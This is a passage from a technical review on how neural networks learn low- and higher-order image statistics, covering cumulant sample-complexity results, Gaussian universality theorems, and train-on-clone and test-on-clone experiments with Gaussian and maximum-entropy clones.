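A separate line of theory concerns how much data it takes to find structure of a given order. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) studies a task with two classes of d-dimensional inputs. One class is standard Gaussian noise, and the other differs from it only along one hidden direction, the "spike". Along that direction, each input of the second class is Gaussian noise plus either √β or −√β, chosen by a fair coin flip, with the sum rescaled to variance 1. The two classes therefore have the same mean and covariance and differ only in cumulants of order four and above.

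The difference is large along the spike. With β = 10, the value used in the experiments with neural networks, the inputs of the second class form two clumps in this direction, centred at ±0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.30. But the direction is hard to find in d dimensions.

With unlimited computing power, a number of examples proportional to d is enough, because one can try every direction. Fast algorithms, whose running time grows only as a power of d, appear to need about d² examples. That lower bound rests on the low-degree conjecture, which researchers have checked on many problems but not proved in general. Fast algorithms need only about d examples to detect a spike in the covariance, where the variance along the hidden direction differs from 1.

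Székely and colleagues found the same gap in experiments. Two-layer networks learned the covariance task when the number of examples grew in proportion to d, but needed about d² examples for the cumulant task. Random-feature models, which keep their first layer at random values and train only the last, needed about d² examples for the covariance task and did no better than guessing on the cumulant task with that many.

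In another experiment, closer to the clone comparisons, networks had to tell simple artificial images with sharp edges from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. The less a network's first layer could change during training, the more examples it needed. On images of only 20 pixels, the most restricted network failed even with 20,000 examples. A network seems to need features that can adapt to the data to use the statistics that a Gaussian clone lacks.

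*Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) gives the number of examples a single neuron needs to find a hidden direction when trained by online SGD, which uses each example once. As with the single-neuron denoiser, the pull towards the direction is proportional to a power of the neuron's small initial overlap with it. If the direction first appears in cumulants of order k, that power is k − 1, and the neuron needs about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, apart from logarithmic factors.

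*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) adds the number of samples needed by FastICA, the most widely used algorithm for independent component analysis. FastICA looks for the least Gaussian directions in unlabelled data whose covariance has first been made the identity, so the data has no covariance spike. The last column of the table gives the number of samples needed to find a fourth-cumulant spike when d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. It leaves out constant factors, which could be large.

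| Method | Spike in the covariance | Spike in the fourth cumulant | Fourth cumulant, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d | d | 3,072 |
| Fast algorithms (conjectured) | d | d² | 9.4 million |
| One neuron, online SGD | d log² d | d³ | 29 billion |
| FastICA | – | d⁴ | 89 trillion |

The rows for unlimited computation and fast algorithms concern detecting that the second class differs from noise, and the other two rows concern finding the direction. Ricci and colleagues also prove that online SGD can get down to about d² on a smoothed version of the loss, but this requires a measure of non-Gaussianity matched to the data, which one could not choose in practice without knowing the answer.

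These results support the order of the stages but predict far too long a gap between them. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18's learning curve diverged from that of the Gaussian clone after about 6,400 images, only twice d. If the divergence required d² images, it would come more than a thousand times later.

### Signals that help each other

Bardone and Goldt trace the discrepancy to the assumption that the signals along the spikes are independent. In their classification task, one class is pure noise, while inputs in the other have a shifted mean and come from the mixed cumulant model, with its Gaussian direction u and non-Gaussian direction v. When the signals along u and v were independent, a two-layer network trained on 128-dimensional inputs went through long plateaus and used the non-Gaussian direction only after more than a million steps. The same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10 showed no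 plateau between the stages of learning.

They then made the signals dependent, so that the coin flip along v always had the same sign as the Gaussian signal along u. The plateaus disappeared, and the network began to use the non-Gaussian structure after about 10,000 steps. The early motion of a single neuron shows why. Let a and b be its overlaps with u and v. Leaving out smaller terms,

da/dt = 2pa + qb and db/dt = qa + 4rb³,

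where p and r are positive numbers that reflect the strength of the two spikes, and q is positive only if the signals are positively correlated. Without correlation, b has only its own cube to grow from. With it, b grows in proportion to a, and a grows exponentially.

At the best learning rate, the neuron then finds both directions with about d log² d examples. A fairer comparison uses the same learning rate in both cases. At a rate just below 1/d, the neuron needs about d² log² d examples if the signals are correlated and at least d³ if they are independent. A small correlation is enough, as long as it doesn't shrink as d grows. The two initial overlaps must also have the same sign, which happens in half of all random starts. This requirement didn't hinder wide networks in the simulations, probably because some of their neurons always start with the right signs.

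Correlated signals also add information about v to the covariance matrix, so the speed-up might have nothing to do with higher-order statistics. To check this, Bardone and Goldt tested their trained network on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real task, including the added information about v. The loss on these inputs began to differ from the loss on the real task after about 10,000 steps, so by then the network was using non-Gaussian structure. Apparently the covariance first moves some neurons towards v, and the higher cumulants then drive the learning.

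The proof covers only one neuron during the search phase, before the neuron's overlaps with the hidden directions become substantial, and it leaves out the shift in the mean. The resemblance between the learning curves cannot show whether natural images contain correlated signals of this kind. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, which applies the same mechanism to denoising, also claims qualitative agreement with experiments and does not expect the timescales to match.

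Ricci and colleagues looked for the search phase in real images by running FastICA on small patches of ImageNet photographs. Given 2d patches as samples, FastICA made no progress. Given 2d², it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start, although their theory for the artificial data requires about d⁴. Third cumulants cannot explain the difference, because the standard versions of FastICA don't detect odd-order cumulants. Heavier tails alone don't explain it either, since the theory still held for artificial data with such tails. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the strong non-Gaussianity of photographs explains it, helped by the large fluctuations at moderate d.

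They also followed the first layers of three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. The average excess kurtosis of the filters' responses to image patches stayed near zero, the Gaussian value, at first, then rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The filters of one network, AlexNet, became the familiar edge detectors during the same period. This timing agrees with the clone experiments and does not depend on the quality of any clone. However, randomly initialised filters give nearly Gaussian responses to almost any images, so the early values alone do not show that the networks were using means and covariances.

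In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) passed Gaussian noise through a polynomial whose coefficients control the cumulants of the output. They trained two-layer networks to distinguish these inputs from standard Gaussian noise, and also tested them on Gaussian inputs with matched mean and covariance. The networks learned the low-order statistics first. However, the coefficients are less independent than they suggest. The variance of a component is c₁² + 2c₂² + 6c₃² for their polynomials, so increasing c₂ or c₃ to add non-Gaussian structure also changes the second-order signal. The matched Gaussian test set accounts for this, but comparing different coefficient settings does not isolate the effect of the higher cumulants.

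*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) studies data in which one direction is hidden from all second-order statistics, but the underlying signals have higher-order dependencies. A non-linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, can find this direction, while a linear one can't. The mathematics is about as tractable as for a covariance spike. How hard a non-Gaussian direction is to learn therefore depends on how its signal is related to the rest of the data, as well as on the order of the cumulant in which it first appears.

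## When a Gaussian clone predicts the whole learning curve

For some models, the learning curve on a Gaussian clone matches the curve on the original data throughout training, even when the original data are photographs. Theorists call the underlying effect Gaussian universality, or Gaussian equivalence. For certain models, replacing the real inputs or features with Gaussian ones that have matching means and covariances changes the error by an amount that vanishes as the dimension grows. Most of the theory compares a model trained and tested on real data with one trained and tested on Gaussian data. A train-on-clone test uses real test images for both networks, so the two comparisons can give different results.

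### Linear models with squared error

One case needs no high-dimensional theory. Suppose a model outputs w·x and training lowers its average squared error. Multiplying out the square gives

E[(y − w·x)²] = E[y²] − 2w·E[yx] + wᵀCw,

where C is the matrix of second moments E[xxᵀ]. Gradient flow is then

dw/dt = η(E[yx] − Cw),

with a factor of 2 absorbed into η. The inputs enter only through E[yx] and C, which follow from the class means, the class covariances and the label proportions. A full-covariance Gaussian clone keeps all of these. From the same initial weights, the model therefore follows the same path on the clone as on the original, and it has the same accuracy on real test images at every step. This is true however non-Gaussian the images are. (SGD adds noise that depends on fourth moments, but the noise is small if the learning rate is.)

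Accuracy on Gaussian test data can still differ from accuracy on the real images. Suppose the network's output for images of the positive class has mean 1 and variance 1. The output is positive for 84.1% of these images if it is Gaussian, but for only 78.9% if it is uniformly distributed with the same mean and variance, even though the squared error is the same in both cases.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights, which doesn't affect the argument. Kernel regression is ridge regression on a large, often infinite, set of fixed non-linear functions of the input, called features. For kernel regression, the argument applies to the second moments of the features, which can depend on higher moments of the pixels. For example, the covariance of the features x₁² and x₂² involves a fourth moment. Showing that a Gaussian clone predicts the learning curve for non-linear features, or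 for losses other than squared error, requires a theorem.

### A theorem for random features

In a random-feature model, the fixed first layer computes p features σ(fᵢ·g) from an input g with d components, where fᵢ is a random weight vector. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that one can replace each feature with

bᵢ = μ₀ + μ₁ fᵢ·g + μ₂ zᵢ,

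where zᵢ is independent standard Gaussian noise. The constants are μ₀ = E[σ(s)], μ₁ = E[sσ(s)] and μ₂² = E[σ(s)²] − μ₀² − μ₁², for a standard Gaussian s. For tanh they are 0, about 0.61 and about 0.17. The replacement keeps the linear part of each feature and treats the rest as noise, which in high dimension gives the right means and covariances.

The theorem has these conditions:

- The components of g are independent standard Gaussians.
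- The number of examples n, the number of features p and the dimension d grow in fixed proportion.
- The label depends on g only through its projection onto one fixed direction.
- The vectors fᵢ are Gaussian and independent of each other and of the data.
- The function σ is odd and has three bounded derivatives.
- The loss is convex and smooth, and the penalty on the weights is smooth and strongly convex.

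If either model's training error then converges to a limit, the other's converges to the same limit. Under a further technical condition on that limit, the test errors also agree. In simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, the errors were already very close for tanh features with a logistic loss and for ReLU features with squared error. ReLU is neither odd nor smooth, so the fifth condition is probably needed only for the proof, not for the result to hold.

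The first condition matters more for clones. Because the inputs are Gaussian from the start and only the features are non-Gaussian, the theorem doesn't show that one can replace photographs with Gaussian images.

### The central limit effect

Hu and Lu replace the real features with Gaussian ones, one training example at a time. Each of the n replacements changes the expected training error by at most about p^(−3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. Since n is proportional to p, the total change is at most about 1/√p.

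To bound the effect of a single exchange, they first fit the weights w without the example in question, so w is independent of it. The effect of adding the example then depends almost entirely on its label and one number, the projection of its features onto w. This projection is a sum of p weakly dependent terms, so by a version of the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian, with the same mean and variance for the real and the replacement features.

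The central limit theorem fails if a few terms dominate the sum. For independent inputs that each have excess kurtosis k, the projection has excess kurtosis

k Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)².

The value of k is −1.2 for uniformly distributed inputs. The projection then has an excess kurtosis of −0.0004 when the weights are spread equally over 3,072 inputs, and −0.6 when they are spread equally over only two. Training can therefore take a network out of the Gaussian regime by concentrating its weights on a few informative inputs.

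Strong correlations are another obstacle. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) proves a related theorem for N inputs of the form xᵢ = σ(aᵢ·c), where c is Gaussian noise and the unit vectors aᵢ may come from a trained generator. Its bound on the distance from a Gaussian includes the sum of (aᵢ·aⱼ)⁴ over all pairs, divided by √N. With N = 3,072 and the same correlation between every pair, this term is below 1 only if the correlation is below about 0.05. At a correlation of 0.3, the term is about 1,400, which makes the bound useless.

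Differences in contrast between images make their projections non-Gaussian, and adding more pixels doesn't fix this. Suppose every image is Gaussian noise multiplied by its own contrast, which is 0.5 for half of the images and 1.5 for the rest. Every projection then has an excess kurtosis of about 1.9. Goldt and colleagues mention that, for random weights, the squared length of the input divided by its number of components must barely vary between inputs.

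*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) reviews such equivalence theorems and concludes that each allows at most weak correlations among features or training examples. The evidence for universality on photographs therefore comes largely from experiments.

### Generated images and real ones

Goldt and colleagues conjecture that the equivalence also holds for deep generators and for weights that depend on the training data. They tested this with a normalising flow, a generator made of invertible steps, which they trained on CIFAR-10. They then trained a two-layer network with two hidden neurons on the flow's images by SGD, using a new image at each step. The labels came from a "teacher", a second two-neuron network of this kind with random weights, which received the flow's input noise instead of the image.

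If the inputs to all four hidden neurons are jointly Gaussian, the test error depends on the ten distinct entries of a 4 × 4 covariance matrix and on the second-layer weights. Goldt and colleagues derived equations for how these numbers change during training. The equations depend on the images only through their covariance and their covariance with the noise. The predicted test error agreed very well with the test error from a single run of SGD.

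Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, extended the comparison to real images. This is a different study from the one that compared two Gaussians with ten on MNIST. The curves show error against the number of training examples, not against training steps, and the theory uses one Gaussian for the whole dataset instead of one per class. The main results from both groups are:

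| Model and measure of error | Images | Labels | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, squared error | Flow trained on CIFAR-10 | Random teacher | Agrees |
| Logistic regression, classification error | GAN trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained teacher | Agrees |
| Ridge regression, squared error | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Real | Agrees, except for very large training sets |
| Ridge regression, classification error | Fashion-MNIST | Real | Fails |
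| Logistic regression, classification error | CIFAR-10 in greyscale | Real | Fails |

For the ridge regression on MNIST, the task was to separate odd from even digits, and one set of features was random, with 1,953 features. On Fashion-MNIST, the task was to separate clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it, using features recorded at several stages of training from a three-layer network with 2,352 hidden neurons. Loureiro and colleagues estimated the covariances from all 70,000 images of each dataset. The predicted error differed from the measured error only when the training set approached that size. The theory assumes that a linear rule produced the labels, so the predicted error falls to zero once the model has recovered the rule, while the real error does not.

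The logistic regression on CIFAR-10 separated animals from everything else. With 1,024 pixels and 2,048 training images, the model's outputs on real images departed from the predicted Gaussian mainly in the tails. The same theory fitted GAN images well, but those images also had labels from a teacher network. The failure on real photographs could therefore come from their higher-order statistics or from their labels. Loureiro and colleagues leave open whether a different teacher would bring the theory closer to the real curve. Labeling the real photographs with the same teacher network would help to separate the two causes.

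A GAN turns Gaussian noise into images through a series of fairly smooth operations. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* cites a proof that, for data made this way, the matrix of inner products between examples behaves like that of a Gaussian mixture. A simple model might therefore do equally well on a WGAN clone and on Gaussians fitted to it, even though people can easily tell the two kinds of image apart.

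### Where the Gaussian prediction fails

The Gaussian prediction fails most clearly for the single neuron trained on two rectangles. Refinetti and colleagues predicted its test error throughout training from means and covariances alone. The prediction was accurate for a neuron trained and tested on the Gaussian clone, but for one trained and tested on the rectangles it stopped being accurate at about time 10. One unit of time is probably as many steps as the input has components, the usual convention for such equations. The neuron eventually reaches zero error on the rectangles, which Gaussian theory can't predict because Gaussian classes always overlap.

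The central limit effect explains this. At first, the neuron's random weights are spread over all the components. Training concentrates them on the two uniformly distributed components that carry the label. Once almost all the weight is on x₂, the projection has an excess kurtosis of nearly −1.2.

Refinetti and colleagues report that Ingrosso and Goldt found a similar breakdown in two-layer networks trained on a simple model of images (*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, 2022). The title suggests a similar mechanism, because a neuron that develops a small convolutional filter sums only a few, strongly correlated pixels.

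Universality can also fail without any change in the first layer. The established results assume that n and p grow in proportion to d. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) describes non-universal behaviour when they grow like d² instead. A likely reason is that a quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients, so a model can learn one from d² examples. The curvature of the features, which Hu and Lu's replacement treats as noise, then becomes useful. CIFAR-10 is far from this regime, since its 50,000 training images are about 16 times d but only 0.5% of d².

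*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* studies failures in data with several classes.

### Surrogates for the path of training

Two papers from 2026 replace the training process with a simpler one. Panahi (2026), in *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*, assumes that the data come from a Gaussian mixture, as they do in a Gaussian clone, possibly with several Gaussians per class. He proves that a slightly perturbed version of full-batch training has exactly the same distribution as a surrogate process that is easier to analyse. The perturbation can be made to vanish as the model and dataset grow, but removing it at finite sizes depends on a claim that he does not prove. One could use this method to calculate a perceptron's learning curve on a large Gaussian clone without training the perceptron,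 but would still have to train it on the original dataset to get the curve there.

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained on labels that depend on only a few directions of the input. Demir and Doğan show that SGD creates structure in the first-layer weights outside these directions, which theorists often treat as noise. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between these parts of the neurons' weights rose from about 4 at initialization to about 63. Their surrogate for SGD keeps the exact updates for the second layer and the informative directions, and simplifies the remaining updates using their mean and covariance. In the limit of large networks, its test error matches that of SGD.

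This result also assumes Gaussian inputs, so it is not evidence about photographs. It does show why a theorem for random features can't simply be applied to a trained network. After training, the first-layer weights are no longer independent random vectors, even when the data have no higher-order cumulants.

### Gaussian statistics in the inner layers

A deep network may be more Gaussian inside than at its input. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022), which Refinetti and colleagues cite, used methods from field theory and found that Gaussian correlations dominate the processing in the inner layers, while the input layer is also sensitive to higher-order correlations. The central limit effect makes this plausible, since a neuron in an inner layer typically adds up the outputs of many others.

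It does not follow that the network ignores the higher-order statistics of its images. Suppose a first-layer neuron outputs λ², where λ is a projection of the image with mean zero, variance σ² and fourth cumulant κ₄. The variance of its output is

E[λ⁴] − (E[λ²])² = (κ₄ + 3σ⁴) − σ⁴ = κ₄ + 2σ⁴.

The second layer can use the fourth cumulant of the image as an ordinary variance. A Gaussian clone of the pixels would give this layer the wrong variance, but a clone that matched the means and covariances of the first layer's outputs would avoid this error. Fischer and colleagues' finding therefore supports Refinetti and colleagues' suggestion to build clones from features as well as pixels.

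### Agreement that comes from the model

If the learning curves for the original dataset and a Gaussian clone never separate, the cause may be the model rather than the data. A linear model trained with squared error would give this result on CIFAR-10, even though ResNet18 benefits from higher-order structure in the same images. One check is to train the same model on an artificial task whose classes differ only in higher-order cumulants, such as the one by Székely and colleagues. If the model can't learn that task from a comparable number of examples, its matching curves on photographs are only weak evidence that the photographs lack useful higher-order structure.

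The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the early agreement in deep networks. ResNet18's curves separate after about 50 steps, or 6,400 images, which is roughly twice the number of input components. Universality holds for random-feature models in this range, where n is proportional to d, but the theorems don't cover ResNet18 because all its layers change during training. One could freeze its early layers at their random values and repeat the comparison. If the curves then stayed together for much longer, the original divergence would depend on the network's ability to learn new features as well as on the higher-order statistics of the images.

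## Training on the original and testing on clones

In a train-on-clone test, the network trained on photographs is the one researchers want to understand, but it serves only as the baseline. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on artificial images, and nobody would use those networks in practice. Belrose and colleagues, presenting at ICML in July 2024, reversed the design of Refinetti and colleagues by training networks only on original datasets and testing them on artificial images throughout training. They think this gives more direct evidence of how commonly used models generalise.

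The test-on-clone design also needs far less computation, since one training run is enough for any number of clones. Every clone is tested on the same weights at each training step, so differences between their accuracies can't come from the random initialization or the order of the training images. The drawback is that the test images are artificial, so accuracy depends partly on how easy the clone is to classify and partly on how the network responds to images unlike any it has trained on.

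### The two criteria

Belrose and colleagues propose two criteria for deciding whether a network uses only statistics up to some order:

1. If an experimenter gives the images of class A the low-order statistics of class B, the network should classify them as B.
2. If an experimenter deletes the information in the higher-order statistics, the network should classify as well as before.

A network can meet the second criterion but fail the first. Suppose either a blue background or the shape of the wings is enough for it to recognise an aeroplane. It would still label a blue, shapeless clone image "aeroplane", so removing the shape would not change its answer. But if someone recoloured a real aeroplane to match the statistics of frogs, the network would still label it "aeroplane" because of the wings. Only the first criterion tests the network on images where the two kinds of evidence conflict.

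Testing the first criterion requires a way to edit real images. Testing the second, deletion, requires clones, and Belrose and colleagues used the Gaussian and maximum-entropy clones described earlier.

### Editing one pixel at a time

Coordinatewise quantile normalisation changes each pixel and colour separately. It finds the rank of a value among the images of class A and replaces it with the value of the same rank in class B. Suppose a pixel in an aeroplane image has the value 200, which is higher than in 90% of aeroplane images. If 90% of frog images have a value below 150 at that position, the edited pixel becomes 150. In symbols,

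y = F_B⁻¹(F_A(x)),

where F_A(x) is the share of class A images with a value of at most x, and F_B⁻¹ converts a share back into a pixel value.

A pixel that was bright compared with other aeroplane images becomes equally bright compared with frog images, so the correlations between pixels mostly survive. In an example from the paper, a photograph of a Pekinese dog is given the pixel histograms of goldfish images. The grass becomes a slightly darker green and the fur turns reddish, but the picture is still obviously of a dog. Belrose and colleagues count this as a first-order edit, although it transfers the variance and all the higher moments of each pixel as well as its mean.

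The bounded mean shift transfers only the mean. It works on the values, from 0 to 1, that one pixel takes across all images of a class. To raise their mean, the method adds the same amount c to every value and caps the results at 1, so each x becomes min(1, x + c), with c chosen to give the target mean. For three images with values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a target mean of 0.7, adding 0.2 would push the last value to 1.1, so the method caps that value at 1 and adds 0.25 to the others, which gives 0.35, 0.75 and 1. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other set of values between 0 and 1 with the target mean is as close to the original values in squared distance. Their pseudocode omits the division that turns a sum into a mean, so a replication needs to follow the formula instead.

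### The Gaussian optimal-transport map

Changing the covariances requires an edit that acts on all pixels together. Let classes A and B have means μ_A and μ_B and covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B. The Gaussian optimal-transport map is

T(x) = M(x − μ_A) + μ_B, with M = Σ_A^(−1/2) (Σ_A^(1/2) Σ_B Σ_A^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_A^(−1/2).

Here Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ. The edited images have mean μ_B and covariance MΣ_A M, which simplifies to Σ_B. This holds whether or not the images of class A are Gaussian.

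With a single pixel, the matrices become numbers and the formula shortens to

M = √(σ_A σ_B² σ_A) / σ_A² = σ_B/σ_A.

The map subtracts the old mean, rescales to the new standard deviation and adds the new mean. Suppose the pixel has mean 120 and standard deviation 65 in class A, and mean 180 and standard deviation 40 in class B. A value of 200 becomes 180 + (40/65) × 80, or about 229. A value of 255 becomes 263, so the map can produce values outside the valid range. If the pixel's values were Gaussian in both classes, quantile normalisation would give the same results for that pixel.

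With several pixels, many matrices produce the right covariance, and M is the one that moves the images least in average squared distance. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each have variance 1 in both classes, and their correlation is 0 in class A and 0.8 in class B. The optimal map replaces each pixel with 0.894 times itself plus 0.447 times the other. A map that keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ would produce the same covariance, but the average squared distance would be 0.80 instead of 0.42.

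Moving the images as little as possible preserves much of what makes them recognisable. In one dimension, shifting and rescaling leave skewness and excess kurtosis unchanged. With many pixels, the map mixes the higher cumulants of class A but doesn't replace them with those of class B. An edited aeroplane therefore has the mean and covariance of frogs and non-Gaussian structure from aeroplanes.

The full set of test images is as follows. In each case, the correct answer is the class that supplied the chosen statistics.

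| Test images | Statistics of the labelled class | Remaining structure |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mean shift | Pixel means | From another class |
| Quantile normalisation | Histogram of each pixel | From another class |
| Gaussian optimal transport | Means and covariances | From another class, linearly transformed |
| Conrad sampling | Pixel means | Maximum entropy |
| Independent coordinate sampling | Histogram of each pixel | Maximum entropy |
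| Gaussian sampling | Means and covariances | Maximum entropy, unbounded pixels |
| Second-order sampling in the valid range | Means and covariances | Maximum entropy |
| Third-order sampling in the valid range | Means, covariances and third-order moments, all approximate | Maximum entropy |

### Networks and datasets

Belrose and colleagues tested the convolutional networks ConvNeXt V2 and RegNet-Y, along with Swin Transformer V2, which computes attention within small windows of the image. They trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFARNet, a set of 200,000 images they drew from ImageNet-21K. Each dataset has ten classes, so optimal transport needs 90 maps per dataset, one for each ordered pair of different classes.

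Training lasted 65,536 steps with batches of 128 images, or about 168 passes through CIFAR-10. ConvNeXt and Swin used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Their learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps and then fell linearly. RegNet-Y used SGD with momentum and no such warm-up, as a check that the results do not depend on the optimiser or the schedule.

The warm-up complicates comparisons of step counts. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero, the first 1,024 steps add up to only about 262 steps at the full rate. Training also used RandAugment, a set of random distortions that includes changes of colour, brightness and contrast. These make the means and covariances of the training images less reliable cues, so they should weaken any reliance on low-order statistics.

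### Accuracy on edited images

On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt assigned the target class to over 40% of the images edited by optimal transport after about 1,024 training steps (about 131,000 images, or 2.6 passes through the training set). Every architecture assigned the target class to well over 10% of edited images at some point in training.

Random guessing would give 10%, but an edit with no effect would give less, because the network would usually assign the image to its source class. If the network's accuracy on real images is p, each wrong class would receive on average (1 − p)/9 of its answers, or 4.4% when p = 60%. The result is therefore further above the relevant baseline than a comparison with 10% suggests.

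The result also falls short of the criterion, which requires the network to classify edited aeroplanes exactly as it classifies frogs. The highest rate to expect is the network's accuracy on real images at the same step, which is still well below its final level after fewer than three passes through the data. Belrose and colleagues measure only how often the network assigns the edited images to the target class. The other images could be assigned to the source class, which would mean that the aeroplane's higher-order structure had outweighed the frog's statistics, or spread over the remaining eight classes.

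Quantile-normalised images had an effect from about step 16 to step 4,096, and accuracy peaked at about step 512. This held for all three architectures, including RegNet-Y, so the warm-up can't have caused the general pattern.

ConvNeXt's accuracy peaked later on the second-order edit than on the first-order edit, which is consistent with the distributional simplicity bias. But the time of a peak depends on when accuracy starts to fall as well as on when it rises. A network that learned means and covariances at the same time would also peak earlier on the first-order edit if it soon began to rely on correlations which that edit leaves unchanged.

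These peaks are consistent with the divergence at about 50 steps in the train-on-clone test with ResNet18. The divergence marks when the network first benefits measurably from something the Gaussian clone lacks. A network can start to benefit from higher-order statistics and still get better at using the covariance for many more steps. The networks and training schedules also differ.

### Accuracy on maximum-entropy images

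Belrose and colleagues found a similar sequence with the clones. Accuracy on first-order images peaked earliest and lowest, followed by accuracy on Gaussian images and then on second-order images within the valid pixel range.

The two second-order clones have nearly the same means and covariances, so a network that used only these statistics should be about equally accurate on both. The trained network's lower accuracy on the Gaussian images suggests that some higher-order property already mattered at the peak. The limits on pixel values are an obvious candidate, because a Gaussian sample can exceed them.

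On some datasets, early in training, some networks were more accurate on images with independent pixels than on real validation images. As with the isotropic Gaussian clone, removing the correlations makes a small difference in average brightness a much more reliable cue, so the networks needn't have learned the pixel means perfectly. Higher accuracy on the clone than on real images is compatible with the second criterion, but it partly reflects how easy the clone is to classify.

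Model size had little effect on the curves. Belrose and colleagues trained ConvNeXt in five sizes, from about 4 to 29 million weights, along with Swin networks of roughly matching sizes, and averaged each curve over three random starts. The agreement is evidence that the sequence isn't peculiar to one size, but we can't infer much about far larger image models from a sevenfold range.

The results on CIFARNet resembled those on CIFAR-10, with somewhat lower peaks on second-order images. Belrose and colleagues suggest that networks may learn to use higher-order statistics faster when images have more pixels. But CIFARNet also contains different photographs and four times as many. Shrinking its images to 32 × 32 pixels and repeating the test would separate the effect of resolution from that of the dataset.

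SVHN was the exception, as none of the networks ever beat chance on its first-order images. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the great variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds in the dataset, which would make first-order features poor cues to the digit.

Such variety can remove a shape from the mean image but leave it in the covariance. Suppose that half of the threes are light on a dark background and the other half are dark on a light one, with equal contrast. The two halves cancel in the average image, leaving uniform grey. But two pixels inside the digit are still bright together or dark together, so their covariance is positive. A network trained on such data could learn nothing from the means and would have to start with second-order statistics. The distributional simplicity bias can therefore lead a network to learn from the means first only if they differ between classes.

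### The failed third-order match

The third-order images are much weaker evidence because Belrose and colleagues could not match the third-order moments and the covariance at the same time, and the optimisation never reached its stopping condition. They report the results for completeness and place little weight on them.

For CIFAR-10 they optimised 1,000 images, which gives about 3 million adjustable pixel values, far fewer than the number of third-order moments. 1,000 images are too few to match even the covariance, because they can vary in at most 999 independent directions, while the shrunken covariance matrix has some variance in all 3,072. The optimisation could at best reproduce the directions of largest variance.

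The third-order images still raised accuracy over the second-order ones in 10 of the 15 combinations of architecture and dataset. The exceptions were all three architectures on SVHN, and RegNet-Y on CIFAR-10 and CIFARNet. Fifteen independent fair coin tosses would give 10 or more heads about 15% of the time, and the combinations are not independent because all three architectures used the same clones. The count is therefore compatible with a benefit from third-order statistics but is only weak evidence for one.

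### Why accuracy on clones falls again

Late in training, accuracy on most edited and artificial images falls, often below 10%. Only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST show little decline. Belrose and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the networks have become sensitive to higher-order statistics.

This could happen in two ways. The network may have learned to rely on structure that the clone lacks, such as edges and object parts, and to give little weight to colour or coarse patterns. Or it may still use the low-order statistics in photographs, but respond unpredictably to a clone's noise-like texture because nothing in its training resembled it. In the second case, poor accuracy on clones would not show that the network had stopped using means and covariances for real images.

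Edited images make the first explanation more plausible. A quantile-normalised image of a dog still looks fairly natural, yet networks stop assigning such images to the target class after a few thousand steps. Accuracy would also be expected to fall below 10% here if the network had gone back to predicting the source class. If a network is 95% accurate on real images and the edit has no effect, it would predict the target class only 0.6% of the time.

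For maximum-entropy images, the second explanation is harder to rule out. The images contain no contrary evidence from another class, so a network that found too little information should remain near 10%. Even if it gave every clone image the same label, it would be right for one class in ten. An accuracy clearly below 10% means the network systematically avoids the correct label, which missing information alone does not explain.

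RegNet-Y uses batch normalisation, but the running averages this involves are unlikely to be the main cause of the rise and fall. ConvNeXt and Swin show the same pattern, and they normalise each image separately.

The simplest further check would be to count how often the network assigns an edited image to its source class. If predictions return to the source class, that would support the first explanation. If they scatter over unrelated classes, that would support the second. One could also apply only part of an edit, using (1 − t)x + tT(x) with t between 0 and 1, and record how large t must be before the prediction changes. Small edits keep the image close to a photograph, so if this threshold grew during training, it would be better evidence that the network was relying less on low-order statistics.

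Another check is to take the network from late in training, freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that layer on Gaussian clones. If it then classified new clone images well, the network's features would still carry the low-order information, and the original last layer would just have been using them in a way that doesn't suit the clones.

### An original with adjustable cumulants

Real photographs leave the experimenter no control over how much non-Gaussian structure the original contains. Üre and colleagues built their polynomial generator for this purpose. It starts with a list z of Gaussian random numbers and computes

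x = Wσ(Fz),

where F and W are matrices and σ acts on each component. They write σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when their input is standard Gaussian. Up to third order,

σ(u) = c₀ + c₁u + c₂(u² − 1) + c₃(u³ − 3u).

If c₂ and c₃ are zero, σ is a straight line and x is Gaussian. Non-zero values add higher-order cumulants.

The original dataset and its Gaussian clone differ only in the generated class, since the other class is standard Gaussian noise in both. Gaussian inputs therefore occur throughout training, so this clone is much closer to the network's training data than a noise-like image is to a photo classifier's training data.

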